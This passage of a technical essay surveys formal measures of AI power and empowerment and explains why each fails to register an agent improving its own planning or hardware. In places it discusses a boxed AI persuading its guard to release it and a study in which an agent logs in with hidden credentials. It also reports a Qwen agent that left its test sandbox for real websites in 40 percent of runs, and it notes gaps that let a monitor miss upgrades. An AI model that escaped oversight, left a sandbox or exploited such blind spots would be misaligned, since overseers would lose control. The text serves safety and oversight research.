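The definition can stay as it is, because a policy already assigns an action to each state. A modeler could write down a policy that acts on a 9-plan search in states with the old machine and on a 99-plan search in states with the new one. But to do this, the modeler would have to know which policy the agent would come up with in every state, for every goal, as its planning improves. In the example this is easy, because every check takes the same amount of computation and the agent checks plans in random order. Real planners take shortcuts and get stuck, and they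 may find nothing until they hit on a new idea. For an agent that thinks better than the modeler, writing down pol would mean predicting plans that the modeler could not have found.

The modeler could instead run the agent on a sample of goals and record what it does. That reveals pol for the agent's current machine, but the effect of a purchase depends on pol for the machine the agent would have afterward.

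Even with a correct, state-dependent pol, the measure can miss the gain from buying the new machine. Suppose the agent works out, on its old machine, that buying the new one first would help with every goal. All its policies then begin with the purchase, and a patient agent scores 0.99 before it has bought anything. The gain of 0.09 shows up only if the agent would not have bought the machine on its own, perhaps because it hadn't noticed the offer. Otherwise, one has to compare its score with its score in a world where the machine is not for sale.

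### Power as what an algorithm can achieve

Turner gave a more intuitive version of the repair in a short 2020 talk, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, which appeared online under his username, TurnTrout. In his example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Your average optimal value is probably still high, because human brains are not secure systems. Some strange series of twitches might incapacitate everyone looking at you, and every optimal policy would begin with those twitches. Turner proposes measuring how well a particular learning algorithm, say one of roughly human ability, would do in your place. The algorithm takes a history of observations and a goal and returns a policy. Your power is its average success over many goals, which is low here because an algorithm of roughly human ability would not find the twitches.

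For an MDP, this is the average over goals of the value of the policy the algorithm returns, which is POWER_pol apart from the scaling. The history matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes, and so affect the policy the algorithm returns later. The stages of knowledge in the lottery example can be represented by a single algorithm given longer and longer histories, and exploring the right room becomes a way to gain power. The measure therefore counts learning as a gain in power, which a maximum over policies cannot do. It still doesn't count replacing the algorithm with a better one, because the algorithm is fixed.

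Ben Pace, in the audience, asked how one could tell which plans a human is able to find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's history or stopping its search after a set time, but said he had no clean answer yet. The time limit is roughly what k stands for in the 999-plan world. Daniel Filan, also in the audience, objected that a network trained to play Atari games is the product of a learning algorithm and has no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner replied that separating goal from algorithm is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, but that anyone applying it to a real system would need to worry about this problem. That is a large concession for overseers, who do want to apply it. Language models partly avoid the problem because one can write a new goal into the prompt.

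Rob Miles asked how an agent's power could ever change over time, since an agent in a box with a good escape plan would seem to already have the power it would gain by getting out. Turner called this the big issue with defining power through optimal value. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs never expects its own power to rise, although events can surprise it. For example, if an agent thinks escape is too hard and someone then lets it out, it has much more power than before.

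On this view, the boxed agent gains power when it thinks of the plan, and gains little more by walking out. This seems the right way to measure power for anyone guarding the box. A measure based on the agent's own planning would jump when the agent worked out what to say to persuade its guard, while optimal POWER would not. But to apply such a measure, the overseer would have to know what the agent had just thought of.

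### The claim that AUP restrains self-improvement

Two years before the talk, Turner had claimed that attainable utility preservation (AUP) would discourage an agent from improving itself. He made the claim in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced the method. In that version, the attainable utility of a goal is the most the agent could expect to achieve over a fixed number of future steps. The penalty adds up the changes in attainable utility across all computable goals, with more weight on simpler ones. Turner measures the penalty in units of a small reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. The designers give the agent a budget of N units, and Turner proves that it never takes an action whose penalty exceeds that budget.

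In the post, Turner conjectured that once an agent is clever enough to see that self-improvement is useful, AUP "steeply penalizes generic self-improvement". He argued that an improvement is worth having only if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of its planning period, and that a more capable agent can do better at nearly every goal. Part of the penalty compares the utilities attainable immediately after the action, over a horizon at least as long as the planning period, so even a temporary improvement would count. Turner therefore expected the agent to make only the minimal improvements its task required. Tuning an algorithm for one job hardly affects other goals, while inventing a powerful general-purpose optimizer helps with almost all of them.

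The argument's weak step is from greater capability to higher attainable utility, because this version of the formula also assumes that the agent follows the best possible plan. The argument works for improvements that raise what even the best plan could achieve, such as acquiring energy or materials. It works for better planning only if "attainable" means what the agent would actually attain.

The difference is large in the 999-plan world. Going from 9 checks to 99 raises what the agent attains by 0.09, averaged over goals. If making a paperclip changed the average by one millionth, and the budget equaled that change, the penalty for the upgrade would be 90,000 times the budget and the agent would never choose it. If the formula uses the maximum and the goals concern only outcomes, the same upgrade incurs no penalty. The post lists among its flaws that its reasons for expecting a heavy penalty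 are informal and that its setup allows no formal treatment of self-improvement.

A commenter on Turner's talk suggested replacing the maximizer in the penalty with the agent itself. The penalty for an action would then depend on how much the action changed the agent's own expected success at a wide variety of goals. If the agent considered a step toward a button that would make it omnipotent, it would expect to take more steps after the first, so the first step would already carry a heavy penalty. But the penalty and the agent's forecast of its own behavior depend on each other, which creates paradoxes. The commenter thought these could be resolved but saw a loophole. If the first step toward the button is also a step toward the agent's proper goal, the agent may expect the penalty to stop it later, and so penalize the first step only lightly.

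By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about AUP for advanced AI, partly for reasons unrelated to the formula. On AXRP, he imagined that designers could reliably set a limit on a system's impact. Competition would push companies to raise the limit gradually, and with many of them deciding independently, he expected someone to raise it too far. A limit on self-improvement would presumably be among the first restrictions companies dropped, since it keeps a system less capable than its rivals. He also said that AUP does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers gave it.

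### A measure for people who make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build limited rationality into the measure from the start. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to have the power of the people around it as its objective. The robot doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It works with a wide set of possible goals, each of which is an event that a person might wish to bring about, and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would succeed if they pursued goal g. Their power in bits is

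W = log₂ of the sum over goals of V(g)^ζ

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliability. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four possible results, each attainable half the time, is worth 0 bits.

The robot's model of human choice serves as pol. In this model, the person follows habit or social convention with some probability. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is roughly the chance that the action leads to the goal and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

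Suppose a person has four buttons, each of which achieves a different one of four goals, with ζ = 2 and no influence from habit. At β = 0 they press the right button 25 percent of the time and have −2 bits of power. At β = 2 they press the right button 71 percent of the time and have 1.0 bits, and at β = 5 they press it 98 percent of the time and have 1.9 bits. A perfect chooser has 2 bits. The buttons are the same throughout, so the whole increase comes from better decisions.

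Heitzig and Potham also allow β to vary with the state, which gives the robot a reason to steer toward situations where people decide well. They list improving human cognition among the things they want the robot to do. Their model is a practical version of a state-dependent pol. It needs far less information than the general version because the modeler supplies a few parameters for each state, which might come from observing people, instead of a complete policy for every goal.

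The formula for human choice is a crude model of thinking, because mistakes in it depend only on how much worse the other actions are and how many of them there are. Adding 996 buttons that do nothing, and counting "nothing happens" as a fifth goal, lowers the person's power at β = 2 from 1.0 bits to about zero, although anyone who could read the labels would ignore the new buttons. The formula also cannot represent a plan that is excellent but hard to think of.

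Some of the modeling choices are meant to encourage good behavior by the robot. For example, people in the model choose their actions as if the robot would do the worst thing that its past commitments permit. Heitzig and Potham say they include this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises and keep its buttons properly labelled, not for realism. One could apply the same formula to an AI agent and let β rise when the agent buys a faster computer, but one would still have to specify by how much.

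### Estimating empowerment from what language-model agents do

For an agent that already exists, one can watch what it does and estimate its power from that. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this for language models that browse websites, play text games and call software tools. They drop the maximum from the definition of empowerment and use the agent's own policy:

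effective empowerment = average over states s of I(A; S* | s)

Here A is the action the agent takes in s, and S* is the state it reaches a random number of steps later. The quantity is the information that A gives about S* to someone who already knows s.

This is hard to estimate by counting when states are described in text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two different states. The method, EELMA, turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, once with the action included and once without it. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate. Song and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, because they could calculate the true value in both.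 The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94.

In these games, changes to an agent's thinking changed its effective empowerment. Removing the prompt's instruction to reason before acting lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger models scored higher in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in the Gemma-3 or Llama 3.2 families. Average reward mostly rose and fell with empowerment.

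Song and colleagues also computed the maximum that classical empowerment would assign. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to this maximum, and so did their rewards. The comparison directly measures the gap that the classical definition misses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

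The measure also detected an agent gaining access. Song and colleagues altered a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) Passwords accounted for most of the effect, and the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. The method is attractive for monitoring because nobody had to specify that logging in mattered.

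Results on realistic tasks were less consistent. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, empowerment and reward were correlated across four models in three of four areas (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). They were unrelated in the shopping area, perhaps because those tasks depend on reasoning about prices. On a customer-service benchmark with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest model scored highest for empowerment on airline tasks. The order reversed on retail tasks, where all three models failed almost every time. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands and received a variety of error messages, which the method counted as influence.

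In another case, a Qwen model did badly on WebArena's copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 percent of its runs it had left the test site for outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as inflating the score, which is fair if the score is meant to predict success at the task. But if the score is meant to detect unwanted power, it should rise when an agent leaves its sandbox.

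The definition has limits that better estimation would not remove. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero effective empowerment, however competent it is, because someone who knows the state can already predict the action. Song and colleagues give their agents many different goals, which makes their actions vary. But varied actions can score well without any skill, as with the invalid commands on the retail tasks. In the 999-plan world, each plan leads reliably to its own final state. If the goals vary at random and γ is close to 1, an agent that picks plans blindly and a perfect planner both score close to log₂ 999, or about 10 bits, so the faster machine makes no difference to the score.

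An ability that the agent never uses during the recorded runs is also missing from the estimate. The researchers compared only agents that they had set up separately, with or without memory or with a larger or smaller model, and no agent in the study upgraded itself. On WebArena, the estimate added only about 5 percent to the cost of collecting the runs, so an overseer could repeat it after every upgrade, but would get the new number only after the upgraded agent had acted.

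## Placing the agent's own computer inside the model

Predicting what a faster computer would do for an agent requires a model in which the agent can gain, lose or damage its computer. An MDP leaves the computer out, because the policy comes from outside the model. The simplest way to include the computer is to treat computing power as a resource, like fuel or steel.

### Resources that buy actions

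*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model of resources to test Omohundro's claim that highly capable AI systems would try to collect them. Computing power was one of Omohundro's examples.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses one action for each region. It also allocates resources from a pool to the regions, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources it has put there. One rule determines the region's next state, and another determines which resources come back out. Unallocated resources stay in the pool. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region.

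A strategy is a sequence of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources it needs at every step. The agent simply takes the best one:

A = argmax over feasible strategies of U(final state)

Extra resources can't hurt this agent, because it can leave them unused. Every strategy that was feasible without them remains feasible, and new ones may become feasible. Resources can include technology, such as a machine that turns one material into another, or whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region.

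Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to extract new resources from the region without using up the ones it puts in, and those new resources must allow a better result elsewhere than it could get without them. The proof compares a strategy that takes nothing with one that extracts the resources and spends them elsewhere. The two do equally well in the region, because the agent is indifferent to it, and the second does better elsewhere, so it does better overall. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

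A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a region that starts with four 0s. It is indifferent to a second region of four bits, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to suppose that humans live. Using only the first region, the agent can burn two 0s to flip the other two, which leaves two 1s. It can get four 1s if it instead burns all four bits in the second region.

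Energy lets an agent in this universe flip bits, but it doesn't help the agent decide which bits to flip. The argmax has already found the best strategy, and would find it just as easily however many bits there were. In terms of the 999-plan world, every agent here has already checked every plan. A computer is therefore useful to such an agent only as an object that unlocks further actions. The theorem supports Omohundro's claim about energy and matter, but it leaves out the main reason a real system might want more processors, which is to think better.

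Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal instrumental goals that their own model can't, such as acquiring computing power, learning truths that are hard to compute and becoming more rational. They also describe a workaround, which they call somewhat ad hoc, in which the agent's actions normally have an effect only once every hundred turns, but certain resources let it act more often.

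Over 1,000 turns, such an agent could go from 10 effective actions to 1,000. If each action is a choice between two moves, the number of possible sequences rises from 1,024 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so most measures of options would increase enormously. This model improves on the standard MDP, in which the environment doesn't change while the agent computes. But the slow agent still chooses each of its 10 actions perfectly, whereas a real program on slow hardware often has to settle for a worse one.

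### A program that the world runs

Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have preferred a model in which the agent is part of its environment. They named a proposal from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) as a possible starting point, though Orseau and Ring were trying to define intelligence rather than power.

Shane Legg scored an agent by the total reward it would collect across a vast range of computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The highest-scoring agent, AIXI, is theoretical and needs unlimited computation. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent designed this way would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell instead compared programs on a given machine, where a program that fails to finish in time produces a default action. Combining these two earlier definitions gives an agent with a fixed number of computation steps per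 turn and a fixed amount of memory. Thinking uses up some of those steps, whereas an agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues could adopt any policy instantly. Because the limits never change, the agent can use its computer more efficiently but can't get a bigger one.

Orseau and Ring therefore move the agent into the environment. They begin with its code and memory, which the environment can now read and alter. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what the next program actually is. Then they move the computation in as well, so that the same laws that govern everything else in the world also carry out the steps of the program. The value of an agent with a given history is

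V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step t, including its code and memory. The function ρ gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility u rates the history so far between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. Since the weights add up to 1, V is a weighted average of utility over the agent's future. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value:

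π* = argmax of V(π₁) over programs π₁ of at most l bits

The formula no longer has separate actions and observations. An action is a change in the world caused by running the program, and an observation is a change that the world makes to the program's memory. The limit l, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the number of bits the programmers are ready to use, applies only to the initial program. After that, the program can grow as large as its environment allows. The formula needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computation takes place.

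Suppose each of the ten steps after the start has a weight of 1/10, and u is 1 when a lamp is on and 0 otherwise. One program needs four steps to work out which switch controls the lamp and keeps it on for the other six, so its value is 0.6. Another program spends the first step moving to a machine that is four times as fast, finds the switch in one more step and keeps the lamp on for the remaining eight, so its value is 0.8. Now suppose a power surge has an even chance of erasing the slower program after the seventh step, which would turn the lamp off. The program's value falls to 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3. The same formula covers operators who replace the program with a better one, since ρ includes anything that people in the environment might do to the program.

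Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a critical pattern called its "heart" survives. The best initial square is therefore the one whose heart lasts longest. Small patterns called gliders may arrive from elsewhere on the grid and destroy the heart, so perhaps the best square detects gliders and avoids them. Nothing in the grid distinguishes the agent's cells from any others, and the heart may drift away from the square where it began.

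Turning V into a measure of power is difficult. V gives a value for one utility function, whereas power concerns many goals. One could average over utility functions, as POWER does, but would then have to decide whether the program changes with the goal. If the program stays the same, it scores 1/2 under independent uniform utilities, however fast its hardware, as does any agent with one policy for all goals. If one picks the best program for each goal, the average measures what a perfect programmer could achieve with l bits and no longer depends on the program that actually exists. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the related criticism that the definition depends on a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it.

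The length limit removes some of the absurdities of optimal policies. In the lottery example, naming one of the special actions took about four gigabytes, so a program of a few megabytes can't have the name built in unless it has a much shorter description. But the messages that would persuade a guard to release a boxed agent fit into a few kilobytes, so the best program of any realistic length may well contain them from the start.

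Whether the best program contains the right messages depends on ρ, which Orseau and Ring allow to be either an accurate model of the world or an estimate that reflects what people know about it. The program contains them if ρ is accurate, but only the designers' best guess if ρ is an estimate. Using an estimate gives a more sensible answer for an ordinary agent, but that answer is no longer an upper bound, because an agent that understands the guard better than its designers do could exceed it.

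Putting the code into the world also lets the environment base rewards on a program's code. Orseau and Ring note that for any program there is an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. Firewalls do something similar when they block a program because of its code rather than anything it has done. In an MDP, two programs that choose the same actions always have the same value, but in this model they may not.

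Orseau and Ring compute the value of every program and select the best, which avoids the question of how an agent should reason about itself. An agent that does its own reasoning cannot avoid that question. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, naive approaches to self-reference can let such an agent put off an important task forever.

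### Options relative to a boundary

Orseau and Ring ask where the boundary between an agent and its environment lies, but they don't settle it. In Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, the modeler chooses the boundary, and the theory describes what follows from that choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of option and environment. A small frame can be drawn as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environments as columns. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* emphasizes that many frames fit the same set of possible worlds.

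An agent can ensure a set of worlds if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside. If the agent can do both, it controls the set, because it can decide whether the actual world will be in it, whatever the environment does.

Suppose a program chooses between an easy job and a hard job on a computer that may run slowly or fast. The program can finish the hard job only if the computer runs fast.

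| Program's choice | Computer slow | Computer fast |
|---|---|---|
| Easy job | Easy job done | Easy job done |
| Hard job | Nothing done | Hard job done |

If the agent is the program alone, it has two options. It controls whether the easy job gets done, since one option guarantees it and the other rules it out. It cannot ensure that the hard job gets done, because that depends on the computer.

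Moving the boundary so that the speed setting belongs to the agent gives the agent four options, the two jobs at each of the two speeds, and leaves the environment with only one state. Two of the options lead to the same result, so the agent can guarantee any one of three distinct results. If the agent is the speed setting alone, and the program's choice belongs to the environment, the agent again has two options. But it can't guarantee any particular result, because the program may choose either job.

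| What counts as the agent | Options | Results it can guarantee | Sets of worlds it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed setting only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Program only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Program and speed setting | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The computer and its four possible runs are the same in every row, so the differences come only from where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines general operations for moving this boundary. Internalizing moves one of the environment's choices to the agent, and externalizing moves one of the agent's choices to the environment. Externalizing the choices of every team member except one gives the situation that remaining member faces.

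These operations naturally describe some upgrades. When a program gains control over the speed of its own processor, a choice that belonged to the environment becomes the agent's. However, the modeler has to replace the smaller table with the larger one. A frame doesn't assume that the agent persists over time, and nothing in the smaller table leads to the larger one. The modeler could instead use a single table whose rows are complete strategies, including "take control of the processor, then do the hard job". But then, as with optimal POWER, taking control would add nothing to the count.

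The counts also depend on which environments the modeler includes. In Garrabrant's example, an agent carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and the weather is rain or sun. The agent controls two sets of worlds. If it can see the weather before it decides, it controls four, so information increases its control. Garrabrant then adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. To control a set, the agent needs one choice that guarantees a world in the set and another that guarantees a world outside it. The meteor is now a possible outcome of every choice, so the agent controls nothing. Assuming that there is no meteor restores the four sets. But a measure of power that falls from four to zero because of one remote possibility needs probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for future work.

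The theory also allows comparisons without counting. One agent is at least as strong as a second if the second could act in the first's environment through some interface. By this test, the program with the speed setting is stronger than the program alone. These comparisons don't rank every pair of agents, and perhaps no notion of power could rank every pair of options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no form of power useful for a wide range of goals can rank all the options an agent might face.

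Cartesian frames describe only what an agent could do. Facts about what it actually does, or about its goals, would have to be added separately. The fast run of the hard job counts as an option for the program with access to the speed setting, even if that program is too simple to think of using the setting.

### What a program could have done instead

A program's state, computer and inputs determine what it will do, or the probability of each thing it might do if chance plays a part. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by keeping the agent outside its universe, and the theory of frames starts by assuming free choice. Orseau and Ring accept that a program has no choice. They say that only whoever selects the initial program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too.

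An embedded agent is one whose computation takes place inside the world it acts on. To count its options, we need a rule for imagining it doing something other than what it actually does. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this is hard by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can compare the results of different presses in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her own action is a fact about that world, and she will take only one.

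Their central example is a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own code and the code of its universe, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Given enough time, though, the program will find a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and take the 5. If it found such a proof, it would take the 5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement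 would make it true, one can also prove the statement, so the proof exists.

The example matters for power because attainable utility depends on the results of actions the agent will not take. If we imagine the program taking the $10 bill and everything else following as usual, it can attain 10. But according to its proof about itself, its two actions are worth 5 and 0, so it can attain only 5.

Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem. If the agent is certain to take the 5, the probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined, but it can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent that took the right-hand path would therefore probably be malfunctioning, which makes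 the path's likely results look terrible. A measure based on these probabilities would give the agent no credit for the right-hand path, even though the path is perfectly good.

An overseer can measure a program's power more easily than the program can, because someone outside the program can replace it with another and work out what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the correct answers seem easy to write down from this position. They add that anyone who can consider swapping agents has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, which is most of the work. The paradox disappears for the overseer, but the overseer must still decide which replacements to allow, and the measured power depends on that decision.

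Suppose a robot faces eight doors but knows about only doors 1 to 4, and its program is about to make it open door 3. Different random numbers would have led it to open door 4. Different goals in its instructions could lead it to open any of the four doors it knows about, and a different program could lead it to open any of the eight. The table gives the number of doors the robot "could" open under each rule, with the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. The last column shows the result after the robot learns about the other four doors, if its present goal still leads it to door 3 or 4.

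| What we allow to differ | Doors | Power | Power after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The random numbers | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The goal | 4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The whole program | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The learning changes the score only under the rule that varies the goal. This rule underlies the policy-finding function of Turner and colleagues, and it works only for programs that have a place to put a new goal. If someone instead opens a corridor with eight more doors that the robot doesn't know about, the score rises from 3 bits to 4, but only under the rule that varies the whole program. An overseer who cares about both better thinking and wider access would need to report at least two numbers. This seems to me a smaller problem than Emmy's, since each rule gives a definite answer, but a program's power is undefined until someone picks a rule.

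It also matters whether we replace an action or a program. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who would never steal. If we leave the applicant's honest code alone and imagine a single theft, the applicant gets the job and the valuables. If we replace its code with code that would steal, the interviewer rejects it. The applicant's chance of getting the valuables is therefore 1 when we replace the action and 0 when we replace the program. Everitt and colleagues excluded such cases by assumption, but they arise whenever someone inspects a program before deciding what access to give it.

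### Measures from 2025 and 2026

We can avoid imagining alternatives by looking only at what the agent does. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that also simulates the agent, much as Orseau and Ring do. It describes the agent's capabilities by the algorithmic complexity of its input-output behavior, which is the length of the shortest program that produces that behavior and then halts. The program runs on the environment itself, so the modeler doesn't have to choose a computer.

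Complexity is a poor measure of power. A million random digits have no short description, so an agent that prints them behaves in a very complex way but achieves nothing. An agent that types the eight digits that open a safe behaves much more simply and achieves more.

*Active Inference* (2026) keeps the formula for empowerment but distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. An agent that wrongly believes that each of a thousand dead buttons lights a different lamp has about 10 bits of subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment. The ideal measure would be "true" empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do, but the paper's own metric is subjective and still assumes that the agent chooses its actions freely. The score rises as the agent learns by exploring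 its environment, but overconfidence can also raise it, so an overseer would have to check the agent's beliefs against the world.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule. If a new chip gives a robot the same control for half the energy, its score doubles, although its ordinary empowerment stays the same. Because this ratio measures efficiency rather than total power, an agent that seizes ten times as much energy and gains ten times as many bits of control keeps the same score. The calculation also takes the interface between the agent and its environment as given, so, like ordinary empowerment, it would need redoing if the robot built itself a second arm.

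## How a fixed list of states and actions decides the result in advance

When a robot builds itself a second arm, whether the arm counts as a gain in power depends on which states and actions the modeler listed beforehand. A small tree of states and actions shows why.

### A tree with a tool in it

An agent makes three moves, choosing between two actions each time. Every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 final states, or leaves, and the agent stays at the one it reaches. Each goal gives every leaf an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the leaf matters. After either first move, the agent can still reach four leaves. The best of four uniform draws averages 4/5, so POWER is 4/5 whichever move it makes first.

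If a tool on the left branch gives the agent three actions at each of the two remaining steps, that branch has 3 × 3 = 9 leaves and a POWER of 9/10, while the right branch stays at 4/5. This ranking is right, but the gain comes entirely from the five leaves that the modeler added. If the modeler had left them out, POWER on the left would be 4/5 however useful the tool was.

Adding the leaves also changes the agent's POWER at the start. From there it can now reach 13 leaves, so its POWER is 13/14, or about 0.93. Taking the tool lowers its POWER to 0.90, just as buying the faster machine lowered it in the 999-plan world. Turner and colleagues avoid part of this oddity by treating power-seeking as relative. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to higher POWER than another action available in the same state, and taking the tool meets that test.

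Their definition also gives an MDP a single list of actions for all its states. The third action must therefore be on the list from the start, but it has the same effect as one of the other two until the agent picks up the tool. Formally, the agent never gains an action. A listed action only stops being redundant, which can't happen with an ability that nobody listed.

If the list is basic enough to cover everything, such as motor currents for a robot or single characters for a program that writes text, POWER includes every skill from the start and still doesn't rise when the agent learns one. Suppose a robot arm learns to throw. If its listed actions are "pick up" and "put down", throwing is missing, and POWER stays the same until someone adds it. If its actions are motor currents, some sequence of currents was always a good throw, and the maximum over policies already included it, so POWER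 stays the same in this case too.

### The ceiling on empowerment

Over n steps with |A| actions to choose from, empowerment cannot exceed

n × log₂ |A|

An outcome can reveal at most which sequence of actions the agent chose, and there are only |A|ⁿ sequences of n actions. Two actions over three steps therefore allow at most 3 bits. The same limit holds for the version Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, in which the agent can react to what it sees.

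The ceiling does not depend on the effects of the actions. A switch that lights a lamp and a switch that cuts off a city's electricity each give their owner 1 bit, if the owner can see the result. Three binary choices that start a factory carry only 3 bits, even if the factory runs for decades.

When empowerment is below its ceiling, new possibilities can raise it. In the open part of the maze described earlier, five-step empowerment is 5.9 bits, about half the ceiling of 11.6, because many action sequences end in the same place. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) note that empowerment in such a grid grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within range. A nearby tool can therefore raise the score, provided the model includes what the tool does.

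Such a jump cannot occur in the tree with the tool, because its nine leaves already give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the maximum for two steps with three actions. Replacing the tool with a far more powerful one would not change this number.

### Comparing one body with another

Klyubin and colleagues use empowerment to assess which bodies are worth having. They calculate it for the agent's body without its controller. They suggest that evolution might favor sensors and limbs that increase empowerment, and their scenarios include the evolution of a sensor.

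The method can handle a second arm. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that several actuators can always be combined into a single variable. An arm with four movements allows at most 2 bits per step, while two independent arms allow 16 combinations, or at most 4 bits. The method correctly ranks two arms above one, but this takes a separate calculation for each body, and evolution or an engineer makes the change from one body to the other.

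To represent a robot building its own second arm within a single model, the modeler can list all 16 combinations of arm commands from the start and let the second arm's commands do nothing until the arm exists. But if the horizon is long enough for the robot to build and use the arm, its empowerment already includes some of the arm's benefit before construction starts.

A robot's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. Suppose the robot can push the box to any of four places, and its only possible sensor is a camera that shows the box's position. Its empowerment is zero without the camera and 2 bits with it, although it can push the box to the same four places either way. This suits a measure of what an agent can knowingly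 do. But someone worried about the robot's effect on other people should use a sensor that covers whatever those people care about, because the harm is the same whether or not the robot can see it.

An agent's empowerment can also rise when it knows more about its situation. Suppose two buttons light two lamps, but on half of all days someone swaps the wires. An agent that doesn't know which kind of day it is can't control which lamp lights up, so its empowerment is zero, but if it knows, its empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment given such knowledge contextual empowerment. They propose building a small memory that summarizes the agent's past actions and observations, and choosing the memory that raises contextual empowerment most. A better memory therefore raises the score, unlike better planning. But the modeler again has to calculate the score separately for each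 memory, and none of these calculations includes the agent's decision to acquire a better one.

### The student and the unread blog

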